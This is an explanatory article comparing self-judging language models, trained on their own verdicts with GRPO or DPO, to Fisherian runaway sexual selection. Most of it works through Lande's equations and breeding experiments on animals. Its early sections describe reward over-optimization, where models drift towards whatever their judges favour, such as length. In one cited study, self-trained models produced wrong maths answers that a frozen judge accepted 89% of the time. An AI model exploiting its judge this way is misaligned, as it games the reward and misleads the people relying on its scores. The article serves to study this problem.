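# Runaway coevolution of preference and trait as an analogy for self-judging models

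## Models that judge their own answers, and why they are compared with peacocks

A self-judging model is a language model trained on rewards that come from its own judgments. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then scores or compares them in response to a second prompt, and training makes the answers that scored well more likely. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) therefore determine both what the model writes and what it rewards. Something similar occurs in sexual selection, where offspring can inherit both a female preference and the male ornament it favours, and the two can push each other to extremes. Whether this happens in language models depends on the details of their training.

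### How training continues after pretraining

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Post-training turns such a model into one that answers in two sentences and stops, partly by having it imitate example answers and partly by trial and scoring.

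In that second part, the model samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an update shifts the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more likely. The model is called the policy when it generates answers. The method is convenient because nobody has to write an ideal answer, but this also means that scoring can only strengthen what the policy already produces at least occasionally. For example, a scorer that gives longer answers higher scores can select for length only if the sampled answers differ in length. Length is here a trait, a measurable feature of what is selected, and a trait has to vary before selection can change it.

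Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one of two update methods that recur in the experiments on self-judging. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. GRPO takes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's own run), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would receive about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and so would answers with scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9, because only differences within the group count.

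Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other, without numerical scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and showed that it doesn't need a separate scoring model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Human labellers chose the preferred answers in the original scheme, but the calculation is the same whoever chooses them.

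### The penalty for moving away

Left to itself, a policy under this kind of pressure can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training compares the policy with a reference model and subtracts a charge from the reward:

reward − β × log(policy's probability of the answer ÷ reference's probability of the answer)

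The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become twice as likely as the reference to write a certain answer. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.07. The average of these logarithms over the policy's answers is the divergence. DPO builds the same comparison into its treatment of pairs, and GRPO usually adds a version of it to its objective. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the scorer is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. For a trait such as length, the penalty is an outside constraint because it applies regardless of the scorer's preference.

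How much it restrains over a long run depends on which model serves as the reference. The mathematics here is short. For a fixed reward, the policy that strikes the best balance gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference's probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If the reference produces a long answer and a short one equally often, and the long one scores higher by exactly β, then at the optimum the long answer is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the short one. Further training with the same reference doesn't change this ratio. But if this policy becomes the new reference and is trained again with the same scores, the ratio rises to about 7.4, and after a third such round to about 20. A trait can therefore keep growing under a constant preference, provided the reference is updated to the latest policy after each round.

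The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training started, according to Lambert, though it can be a later checkpoint. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained to reason at length, also updated its reference periodically. As *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out, repeated DPO typically uses the previous round's policy as the next reference, so any bias the policy picked up from noisy preferences carries over into the next objective.

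There are good reasons to move the reference. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of unusually long training runs, the KL term came to dominate the objective, and the policy almost stopped improving until the researchers reset the reference. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that under a simple training method with a fixed reference or no penalty, the probability of the best answers can fall almost to zero even while average reward rises. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps. Repeated resets avoid this problem, at least in the simplified models that the paper's guarantees cover. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also note that some current recipes omit the penalty.

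All of this assumes that the reward is worth maximising. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failed training runs, describes the opposite case, in which reward and distance from the reference rise steadily while performance on a separate test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. When the reference is meant to hold the policy near the original model, the guide recommends keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier. This conflicts less than it seems to with the recommendation to reset the reference. Resets help a policy reach whatever the reward favours, which is useful when a program checks the answers but much less so when the reward is a matter of taste.

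In a University of Chicago experiment, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated cycles of DPO in which the latest model's answer was always marked as better than the original model's. The trait often grew when each cycle continued from the last one's weights, in some runs until it could hardly grow further, but it mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. The model that began each cycle was also the DPO reference, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference. The experiment also involved no judge, because the rule for choosing the better answer was set from the start.

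### Judges, and judges that share the policy's weights

A program can often score a sum or a piece of code by comparing the result with a known answer or by running tests. Much of what people want from a language model has no answer key. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, mention creative writing and open-ended questions, where several quite different answers may be good, and add that human evaluation grows more expensive as the model's output gets longer. Laboratories therefore use models as judges to score or compare answers. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) traces the development of these judges from reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, to general language models prompted for a verdict, sometimes with a list of criteria for the task.

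A judge's score is a proxy for what its designers wanted, and training hard against a proxy tends to expose the difference. Lambert calls this over-optimization and regards it as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. Judges also have preferences that their designers did not intend. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind experiment on moral argument, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that their judge favoured the longer of the arguments it compared before they corrected for this.

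Usually the judge is a separate model whose weights stay frozen while the policy trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saw this as a bottleneck because a frozen judge cannot improve along with the policy. Their model, built at Meta and New York University, wrote four answers to each prompt and then, under a different prompt, scored each one out of five. The best and worst answers became a pair for DPO. The trained model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues went further and let the judge change at every training step.

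A frozen judge's preference (its tendency to favour more of some trait) stays constant throughout the experiment. But when the judge and writer share weights, every update meant to change the writing also alters the network that does the judging. The coupling between preference and trait is how far the preference moves when selection moves the trait. Sharing weights makes coupling possible but doesn't determine its size or direction. A model that has learned to write longer answers might come to favour length more strongly as a judge. It might equally judge as before, because judging uses a different prompt and may draw on partly different features of the network.

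An anchor, such as fresh verdicts from people, could hold the preference in place by pulling it back to a fixed standard. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on judging examples that agreed with human rankings before the first self-scored round. After that, the DPO pairs came from the model's own scores. A KL penalty is a weaker safeguard for the preference, since it normally acts on the answers and affects the verdicts only through any weights used for both.

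### The peacock, and what to ask of each case

The biological idea goes back to the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. Peahens differ in how much they favour long tails, and peacocks differ in how long their tails are. A hen with a strong taste for long tails will tend to mate with a long-tailed male, and their chicks inherit genes for both, although only the sons grow the tail and only the daughters act on the taste. Over generations, the two kinds of gene come to occur together in the same birds. When the hens' choices make long tails more common, they therefore also make the taste for them more common, which strengthens the selection for longer tails. Tails can become far longer than was ever useful before predators or the resources needed to grow them stop the process. In a self-judging model, shared weights might link the model's preferences to its answers as shared inheritance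 links the taste to the tail, which is why people, at first in forum posts, have compared the two.

The comparison is useful only if it can be wrong, so it needs a test. A case counts as runaway only if the trait grew, the preference grew, and each caused the other to grow. If the trait grew to satisfy a preference that stayed the same, the case is exploitation of a fixed preference, a common problem in machine learning that can be explained without the analogy.

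Suppose a judge picks the longer of two otherwise equally good answers 55 times in 100. The policy starts out writing 200-word answers, and after three rounds of training it writes 380-word ones. To find out whether the judge's preference has changed too, researchers test it after every round on the same set of paired answers, one of 200 words and one of 220. If the judge still picks the longer one 55 times in 100, the policy has exploited a fixed preference. If the figure has risen from 55 to 62 to 71, the preference has grown as well, and runaway becomes possible.

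Runaway coevolution is still only a possibility here, because the judge may have changed for an unrelated reason. To test for it, the researchers would have to repeat the training with the original judge frozen. If the answers still reach 380 words, the judge's stronger preference wasn't needed to make them longer. The researchers would also have to check whether longer answers change the judge's preference, for instance by training the model on long answers without any judging and seeing whether its verdicts on the test set shift.

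The amount by which answers lengthen does not show whether the judge's preference is fixed or growing. A fixed preference for the longer of two answers can drive them to absurd lengths if nothing counteracts it, while under a fixed preference for answers of about 400 words, the growth would stop by itself. The distinction matters for the remedy. A length penalty that balances the judge's bias in the first round should keep balancing it if the preference is fixed, but will eventually be too small if the preference is growing.

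Real experiments seldom include all of these checks. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, made one of the most useful. Zhou trained models on their own verdicts about school mathematics and kept a frozen copy of the starting judge. For one model, that copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers before self-training and 89% after it. The model's writing had moved towards what the original judge was already inclined to accept, as in exploitation of a fixed preference, but the live judge may have changed too. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran no comparison against a fixed judge, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their model's new style of argument came from self-judging or would have appeared under any judge that rewarded good argument.

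## How a preference and a trait can drive each other: Fisher and Lande

Fisher set out his argument in a 1915 essay and returned to it in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). He wanted to explain why females in so many species choose showy males when the showiness seems to be of no use to the females. His answer applies even where males contribute "nothing but gametes" (Lande and Arnold, 1985) and give the female no food, protection or help.

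The process needs an initial preference. Fisher thought that females would first attend to "certain conspicuous points which readily attract attention" (quoted in Bailey and Moore, 2012, *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*). Suppose that male birds with slightly longer tails also fly slightly better. A female that picks such a male has chicks that survive better than average, so the preference for longer tails spreads.

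Once enough hens share the taste, a long tail also helps a male attract mates. A hen that chooses a long-tailed male will have sons that other hens choose, and through them more grandchildren, even after tails have grown past the best length for flight. Since her daughters inherit her taste, tail and taste grow together, and Fisher reasoned that the change would speed up in proportion to how far it had already gone. He expected it to stop when long-tailed males died often enough to cancel their success with hens, or when so few males survived that being preferred no longer made much difference.

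The argument does not require a long tail to remain a sign of health or vigour. According to *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012), biologists doubted the argument for decades because it relied on a statistical association between two sets of genes and nobody had worked out whether that association would be strong enough.

### Why choosy mating links the genes

A small calculation shows how the association arises. Suppose each bird has one copy of each gene. Half the birds carry a gene for long tails and the rest carry one for short tails. Half also carry a gene for choosiness, which is at first independent of tail length. Every choosy hen mates with a long-tailed male, the other hens mate at random, and each chick gets each gene from its mother or its father with equal odds. Among the chicks, 55% of those with the long-tail gene also have the choosiness gene,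 compared with 42% of those with the short-tail gene.

The choosiness gene is still at 50% overall, because all the hens had equally many chicks and the successful males were no more likely than others to carry it. In the next generation, long-tailed males again father more than their share of chicks, but now they are more likely than other males to carry the choosiness gene, so it rises to a little over 51%, although no hen has had more chicks by being choosy. In the calculation, each gene passes to the chick independently of the other, so the two can sit on different chromosomes.

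Real birds carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, trace how the association builds up in such animals. A long-tailed male is more likely than average to have a choosy mother and a long-tailed father, so he tends to carry the gene for the taste on chromosomes from his mother and the gene for a long tail on chromosomes from his father. When he makes sperm, his chromosomes exchange segments and are shuffled, which can put both genes into one sperm cell, and a chick from that sperm inherits them together. In one simulation, the researchers removed this association between genes inherited from the same parent in every generation, and the taste still spread, but more slowly.

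Reshuffling also separates genes, so the association persists only while hens keep choosing. Bocedi and Reid (2014), in *Evolution of female multiple mating*, simulated populations in which many genes affected a male display and a female preference, and each female chose among a random sample of males. Because the genes were unlinked, any covariance between display and preference had to come from those choices. When choosing carried no penalty, the two could run away together, and Bocedi and Reid had to cap the display at an arbitrary 60 to avoid numerical errors.

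Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model follows two genes, one for a male ornament that lowers survival and one for a female taste for it. The ornament gene disappears, spreads to every male, or stops at a frequency where deaths and matings balance. These balance points form a line, with one for each frequency of the taste. Kuijper and colleagues explain that the ornament spreads only if the taste is fairly common at the outset. In Veller and colleagues' version, the full ornament cut survival by a fifth, and the choosiest females were three times as likely to mate with a fully ornamented male as with a plain one. The ornament gene, which started at 5%, spread when the taste gene started at 25% and dwindled when the taste gene started at 15%. But two genes cannot produce a lasting runaway, because once every male has the ornament, females have nothing left to choose between and the taste stops spreading.

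### Lande's model

Russell Lande's 1981 model avoids this limit by treating both tail length and preference as quantities that many genes each affect slightly, as with human height. It tracks the males' average tail length, z, and the hens' average preference, y. When y is zero, hens are on average indifferent. When y is positive, they favour longer tails than the males around them have, and when it is negative, they favour shorter ones. The tail length best for survival is T.

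Selection pushes on the tail with a force

F = b·y − c·(z − T)

The first term is the mating advantage of a longer tail, which grows with the preference and with b, the strength of mate choice. The second is the outside cost. It grows with the distance between the average tail and the useful optimum, and with c, the strength of natural selection. In each generation,

change in z = ½ × G × F

change in y = ½ × B × F

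G is the genetic variance in tail length, or how much males differ in length because of genes they can pass on. B is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference, and it is positive when birds with genes for longer tails also tend to carry genes for a stronger preference for them. The ½ appears because only males grow the tail, so selection acts on only one of each chick's parents.

The second equation has no term for direct selection on the preference. Lande assumed that a hen's taste affects neither her survival nor her fertility, so the preference changes only as a side effect of selection on the tail. For every unit the tail changes, the preference changes by B/G.

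Movement stops when F is zero, which happens wherever

z = T + (b/c)·y

For each strength of preference, there is a tail length at which the mating advantage exactly offsets the loss in survival. Together these points form the line of equilibria. If hens are indifferent, that length is T, and if they strongly prefer long tails, it may be far above T. Selection doesn't favour any point on the line over the others, so a population can drift along it by chance.

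Whether a population near the line moves towards it or away from it depends on what one generation of change does to F. The growth in preference raises F by b times the change in y, and the growth in the tail lowers it by c times the change in z. Putting in the two equations gives

change in F = ½ × F × (b·B − c·G)

If b·B is smaller than c·G, the push weakens every generation and the population settles. If it is larger, the push strengthens every generation. Dividing by G gives the condition for runaway:

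(B/G)·b > c

In words, each extra unit of tail must bring enough extra preference to outweigh the extra harm of carrying it. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021) write Lande's result in almost this form in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*.

### Three populations with the same start

Suppose T = 0, G = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 0.05, and a population starts with an average tail of 0 and an average preference of 1. The first push is 0.1, so the tail grows by 0.05. If B is 0.2, the preference grows by 0.01. That adds 0.001 to the mating advantage, while the longer tail adds 0.0025 to the cost, so the push drops to 0.0985. If B is 0.6 instead, the preference grows by 0.03 and adds 0.003 to the mating advantage. This is more than the 0.0025 added to the cost, so the push rises to 0.1005.

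With these values, a preference of y can support a tail of 2y. At the start, the gap between the tail that the hens' preference would support and the males' actual tail was 2. After one generation, it narrowed to 1.97 in the population with the weaker covariance and widened to 2.01 in the one with the stronger covariance. The table shows both populations over further generations, along with a third in which B is zero, so the preference cannot change. Each cell gives the average tail, then the average preference.

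| Generation | B = 0 | B = 0.2 | B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 and 1.00 | 0.05 and 1.01 | 0.05 and 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.8 and 1.0 | 2.6 and 1.5 | 6.5 and 4.9 |
| 200 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 3.2 and 1.6 | 17.1 and 11.3 |
| 400 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 3.3 and 1.7 | 63.5 and 39.1 |

When B is 0, the tail evolves to 2 and stops, which is exploitation of a fixed preference. When B is 0.6, the tail runs away, but slowly, with the push taking about 139 generations to double. The dividing line is B = 0.5, where the tail would grow by 0.05 per generation indefinitely.

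In the middle population, the tail and the preference each contributed to the other's growth. With a fixed preference, the tail would have stopped at 2 instead of 3.3. Runaway requires this mutual growth, but mutual growth is not sufficient, because this population still settles. To tell it from the last population, an observer would need to know whether the change was speeding up or slowing down, which the tail after one generation doesn't show.

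Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, compare the stable case to a ball resting in a valley and the unstable one to a ball perched on a ridge. They reviewed 20 models built on Lande's framework and found that both outcomes are possible in every one. They suggest the stable outcome may be more common in nature because it needs less extreme genetic values. A stable population can still evolve a very long tail if its preference is strong enough, so an extravagant trait alone is poor evidence of runaway.

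The figure of 63.5 depends on Lande's assumption that G, B, b and c stay constant, which is doubtful over hundreds of generations of strong selection. Mead and Arnold report that genetic variances and covariances are stable in some populations and over some timescales but can shift considerably in others, particularly in small populations. The growth would also stop sooner if the harm to survival rose faster than linearly as the trait grew.

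### Tails could just as well shrink

The equations apply equally to growth and shrinkage. If the population with B = 0.6 had started with a preference of −1, every number in its column would have the opposite sign. Males would have evolved ever shorter tails, and hens would have evolved an ever stronger preference for short tails.

Tails can start to shrink even when hens prefer long ones. Suppose the average preference is 1, as before, but the average tail starts at 4, perhaps because a few unusually long-tailed males founded the population. A preference of 1 supports a tail of only 2, so the push is −0.1. Tails shorten, and the preference for long tails weakens with them because of the covariance. After about 31 generations the average hen is indifferent, and then hens favour shorter and shorter tails. The direction of a runaway therefore depends on which side of the line it starts. The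 choice of ornament is similarly arbitrary, because the argument works for any feature that varies among males and that females can perceive.

Real ornaments are exaggerated far more often than they are reduced. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection*, surveyed 148 articles on mate choice in 97 species. Many ornaments, such as courtship calls, have no reduced form because having none is best for survival. But among 40 examples involving the size or shape of a body part, 34 were clearly preferences for exaggeration, and the other six were mostly ambiguous or dependent on circumstances. They conclude from their own model that differences in cost cannot fully explain the imbalance, and suggest that larger ornaments are easier to see. If so, the direction is arbitrary in Lande's equations but not in animals,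 because their senses favour larger ornaments from the start.

### What if each hen has a favourite length?

Runaway can happen even if each hen has a fixed favourite tail length. Hens differ in their favourites and pass them on, so the average favourite can change from one generation to the next. If every hen in every generation favoured a tail of exactly one metre, tails would grow to that length and stop. *Evolution of Female Preferences*, a textbook supplement from CSHL Press, explains runaway using hens with fixed but differing favourites.

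Still, the objection is partly right. Lande considered three types of preference, and a favourite length, which he called an absolute preference, is the most stable of them. Let y now stand for the average favourite length. The mating advantage then depends on how far tails still fall short of it, so in simplified form the push becomes

F = b·(y − z) − c·(z − T)

Longer tails now reduce the push in two ways, by harming survival more and by bringing males closer to what hens want. The same steps as before give a stricter condition for runaway, (B/G)·b > b + c. In the worked example, B would have to exceed 1.5 instead of 0.5.

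A covariance that large is hard to get. B cannot exceed the square root of G × H, where H is the genetic variance of the preference. With G at 1, a B of 1.5 would require H to be at least 2.25 even if tail and preference genes were perfectly correlated, and at least 9 if their correlation were 0.5. This fits the finding in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected* (Hall, Kirkpatrick and West, 2000) that absolute preferences lead to runaway only if females differ very widely in what they prefer. In the simulations in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, covariance arose from the matings themselves, and with absolute preferences it never became large enough to meet Lande's condition.

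The other two types lack this brake. Under a relative preference, a hen favours males whose tails exceed the current average by a set amount, such as two centimetres, so the length she prefers increases as tails lengthen. Under an open-ended preference, she always favours a longer tail. In both cases the mating advantage stays at b·y however long tails become, so the original condition applies. Hall and colleagues found open-ended preferences particularly prone to runaway. A judge that always favours the longer of two answers has an open-ended preference, while one that favours answers of about 400 words has an absolute preference.

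### When choosing has a cost

Lande's model assumes that hens lose nothing by choosing among males. A real hen may spend time and energy comparing them, or expose herself to predators while doing so. Even a slight loss of this kind changes the long-run result, because it restrains the preference.

Suppose the fitness cost of a preference pushes the average preference back towards zero with a force of k·y. Everywhere on Lande's line, the push on the tail is zero, so nothing counters the cost, and the preference shrinks unless it is already zero. The tail follows, and the population moves along the line until hens are indifferent and tails are back at T, the only equilibrium left. Troy Day stresses in *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences* (2000) that in these models this happens no matter how small the cost is.

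It may take a long time. In the example with B = 0.2, suppose H = 1 and k = 0.001. The population first climbs towards the line, covering half the remaining distance about every 47 generations. It then slides back towards zero, covering half the remaining distance only about every 850 generations. A biologist who studied the population in between could easily mistake its long tails for a permanent state.

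Lasting exaggeration therefore needs something else. Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee proposed one candidate in 1991: mutations tend to damage an elaborate ornament more often than they improve it. If mutation makes tails a little shorter in every generation, selection has to keep favoring longer tails just to hold their length steady. That selection also raises the preference through the covariance, which can offset the fitness lost by choosing. If mutation in the example shortens the average tail by 0.001 per generation, the population settles at a modest but lasting exaggeration, with a preference of about 0.42 and a tail of about 0.79.

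Day found that female preferences also evolve easily, even when they reduce females' survival or fertility, if the most useful tail length differs from place to place within a species' range. Bocedi and Reid list several more mechanisms, including displays that depend on the male's condition. All these mechanisms keep males genetically different, so choosing among them continues to have consequences.

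A cost of choosing makes runaway harder but does not always prevent it. With the cost included, the population moves away from its equilibrium if

b·B > c·G + k·H

For B = 0.6 and k = 0.001, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.051, so the runaway still starts. A k above 0.01 would prevent it. Hall and colleagues also found, for a wide range of preferences, that direct selection on the preference makes runaway less likely, but a strong enough correlation between mates can still produce it.

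In some populations, tail length and preference may never settle. If a longer tail barely reduces survival near the optimum but reduces it sharply further out, tail and preference can run away until the sharp drop in survival stops them. Because being choosy lowers females' fitness, the preference then weakens, tails shorten, and the process can begin again. Mead and Arnold describe such cycles in several families of models and suggest that they could help explain why male ornaments vary so much among related species of newts and jumping spiders.

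### Coupling from other sources

A runaway can also occur without mate choice. Moore and colleagues modelled males that fight over mates, without female choice. Each male carries a signal, such as an earwig's forceps, and rivals are less aggressive towards males with larger signals. The signal is genetically correlated with body size, so selection for larger signals also produces larger bodies. This makes opponents more dangerous and the signal more valuable. Body size takes the place of preference, and the condition for runaway has the same form as Lande's. In Moore and colleagues' example, signal and body size settled when the genetic covariance between them was 0.4 and ran away when it was 0.8.

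Moore and colleagues expect this covariance to be much larger than the one in mate choice, because some of the same genes affect both signal and body size. Reshuffling cannot separate two effects of a single gene, but it constantly breaks up the association between a gene for a tail and a different gene for a preference.

Bailey and Moore removed the need for genetic covariance altogether by letting a female's preference depend on the males she meets. Female field crickets, for instance, become choosier after hearing more attractive songs. If each unit of male trait raises the preference by an amount ψ through experience, the condition becomes

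(B/G + ψ)·b > c

With the values of b and c used above, the sum in brackets has to exceed 0.5 for runaway to occur. A population with B/G of 0.2 would settle if its females didn't respond to experience, and one with ψ of 0.4 would settle if it had no covariance, but a population with both would run away. A weak or missing genetic correlation therefore doesn't rule out runaway in a species whose females learn from the males around them. Estimates of ψ in different populations of one cricket species range from about −0.6 to 0.4, and where it is negative, experience works against runaway.

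## What tests in animals found

Lande's equations do not determine how strongly ornament and preference are coupled in real animals. Biologists have tested this mainly by breeding males for a larger or smaller ornament and checking whether females' preference also shifts, or by comparing brothers' ornaments with their sisters' preferences. A match between ornaments and preferences is not enough to show genetic covariance. Fowler-Finn and Rodriguez (2016), in *The causes of variation in the presence of genetic covariance*, point out that the two often correspond closely across populations and species, but this could also happen if ornaments adapted to preferences that never changed.

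### Breeding for the ornament, then testing the preference

Stalk-eyed flies have their eyes at the ends of long stalks, and the males' eyes are much farther apart than the females'. Wilkinson and Reillo (1994), in *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*, bred some flies from males with wide eye spans for their body size and others from males with narrow ones. After 13 generations, females from the wide-span lines preferred wide-span males, as did females from an unselected population, but females from the narrow-span line preferred narrow-span males. The experiment had not selected females for their preferences, so the reversal suggests that genes for the preference were inherited together with genes for eye span.

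Herdegen-Radwan, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) point out in *What do orange spots reveal about male (and female) guppies* that the comparison involved one narrow-span line and two wide-span ones. This is a weakness because preferences can drift by chance in a small captive population, and a single line cannot show whether drift or selection on the males caused the change.

Results from guppies were also ambiguous at first. Male guppies have orange spots, which females in several populations prefer. When Anne Houde selected males for orange in 1994, the females' preference shifted over the first two generations, but according to Herdegen-Radwan and colleagues the shift had disappeared by the third. Brooks and Couldridge found a shift in guppies in 1999, but only with the less strict of their two statistical tests. Ikeda and Maruo had found no shift in a fruit fly species in 1980.

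Herdegen-Radwan and colleagues used more lines and more generations. From 300 male guppies, they took the hundred with the most orange for their body size and the hundred with the least, and divided each hundred among four lines. Each line also received 25 randomly chosen females, which mated freely with the 25 males. In later generations, they kept the 25 most or least orange of about 200 sons in each line. Free mating was necessary for genes for orange to become associated with genes for preferring it. Breden and Hornaday had earlier found no shift in preference, but they had not let their fish choose mates.

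After six rounds of selection, the researchers let each female swim between a male from the high-orange lines and one from the low-orange lines. Females from the high-orange lines spent about 51% of their time with the high-orange male, compared with about 41% for females from the low-orange lines. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Females from the high-orange lines were also close to indifferent, so the experiment is better evidence that a preference can weaken along with an ornament than that the two can grow together.

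A runaway also requires the altered preference to change which males breed, and here it apparently did not. The researchers put a high-orange and a low-orange male in a tank with one female for two days, then repeated the test with a female from the opposite lines. Of the high-orange males, 81% fathered offspring, compared with 42% of the low-orange males, and their advantage was about as large with females from the low-orange lines as with females from the high-orange lines. The area of orange did not predict success, and the two groups of males did not differ detectably in courtship, boldness or sperm speed. Some unidentified advantage of the high-orange males seems to have outweighed the females' preference.

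Hall, Lindholm and Brooks (2004), in *Direct selection on male attractiveness and female preference fails*, selected guppies on their behaviour rather than on an ornament. They used mate-choice trials to breed separate sets of lines from the most attractive males, the least attractive males and the females with the strongest preference for attractive males. After three generations, neither attractiveness nor preference had changed detectably. Earlier estimates of heritability had led them to expect attractiveness to shift by 0.34 to 0.58 standard deviations, but the shifts they observed were less than a tenth as large and inconsistent in direction.

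They offer several explanations. With only two lines per treatment, the experiment could have missed a modest change in preference. Preference also seems to be barely heritable in this population. A male can attract females with orange spots, iridescence or a large tail, so different lines may have evolved in different directions. Females from the lines bred from unattractive males also had the most young, so a hidden disadvantage of attractiveness may have cancelled part of the selection.

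### Comparing brothers and sisters

In 1993, Theo Bakker used the family approach with three-spined sticklebacks, whose males turn red in the breeding season. According to Frozen Evolution, the website of an evolutionary biology textbook, he studied 103 sons and 61 daughters of six pairs. He measured how red the sons were and how long each daughter spent near the redder of two males. Families with redder sons tended to have daughters with a stronger preference for red. The brothers and sisters grew up apart, so the daughters could not have learned this preference from their brothers. The result supports genetic coupling, although it rests on very few families.

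Later estimates of the genetic correlation between ornament and preference vary widely. A correlation of 0 means that the genes for the two are unassociated, and 1 is the maximum. In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* (2014), Derek Roff and Daphne Fairbairn found only four cases in which researchers had measured both on the same scale.

| Species | Genetic correlation | Standard error |
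|---|---|---|
| Collared flycatcher | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Collared flycatcher, another study | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Wax moth | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Texas ground cricket | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate. For the second flycatcher estimate, that range runs from −0.35 to 0.93, so it rules out very few values.

*The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (2014) pooled the published studies and concluded that genetic correlations between preference and trait are rare and weak overall. *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (2016) attributes the many null results to experiments too small to detect a weak correlation. An 80% chance of detecting an ordinary correlation of 0.5 requires about 30 pairs of measurements, but a correlation of 0.2 requires about 190 and one of 0.1 about 780. Genetic correlations require even more data because researchers have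 to infer them from relatives.

The breeding can also weaken the association that researchers want to measure, a problem discussed in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them*. If experimenters assign mates at random, reshuffling roughly halves the association between genes on different chromosomes each generation. A correlation of 0.2 in the wild could therefore fall to about 0.1 after one generation in the laboratory and 0.05 after two.

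### How strong a correlation can mate choice produce?

Roff and Fairbairn used simulations to estimate how large the correlation should be. Each simulated population had 10,000 animals, with 100 genes affecting the male trait and another 100 affecting the preference. Real females see far fewer males than Lande assumed when he let them choose from the whole population. Across 20 species for which Roff and Fairbairn found counts, females inspected 4.5 males on average, and peahens inspected three.

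When simulated females could inspect at most five males, the genetic correlation between preference and trait stayed at or below 0.2. With 20 males, it reached 0.4. It approached 1 only when females could inspect 100 males, were very choosy and varied much more in their preferences than males did in the trait. Depending on how females searched, between 87% and 99% of the combinations tested gave a correlation below 0.2. Roff and Fairbairn think the correlation is below 0.1 in most natural cases.

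In Lande's notation, if tail length and preference each have a genetic variance of 1, a correlation of 0.2 means that B is 0.2. The population in the worked example whose tails settled at 3.3 had this value. It would run away only if b, the strength of mate choice, were more than five times c, the strength of natural selection on the tail. With a correlation of 0.1, b would have to be more than ten times c. Even then, the preference would grow by only a tenth of a unit for each unit of tail. Roff and Fairbairn therefore expect coevolution in most species to be very slow, if it happens at all. They think it is most likely to be fast in species whose males display together at one site, where females can compare many of them.

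In some of Roff and Fairbairn's simulations, males became extreme while females changed little. Females in these runs had relative preferences, so the size they favoured rose with the average of the males they had inspected. When natural selection opposed extreme males and females could inspect at least 20 males, the male trait moved 6.6 standard deviations while the average preference moved only about 0.5. Roff and Fairbairn stopped the runs when fewer than 1% of males survived, because extinction was then inevitable. They call this runaway, but the females' rule for choosing males had hardly changed, which makes it closer to exploitation of a fixed preference. They also doubt that the male trait would become so extreme in nature, where finding such rare males would be increasingly burdensome for females.

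### Other reasons to prefer an ornament

Besides attractive sons, a female that chooses an ornamented male may gain direct benefits, such as food, a good territory or help with the young. In that case, females with preferred mates should raise more offspring straight away, whether or not the ornament is heritable. Direct benefits are a less plausible explanation for female choice in guppies, whose males contribute little besides sperm.

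The ornament may also be an honest signal, meaning that its size reliably reflects the male's condition, for instance because a sick male lacks the resources to grow a large one. If good condition is partly heritable, a choosy female gets "good genes" for her young. Her offspring should then be healthier or more fertile, a benefit beyond her sons' success in attracting mates.

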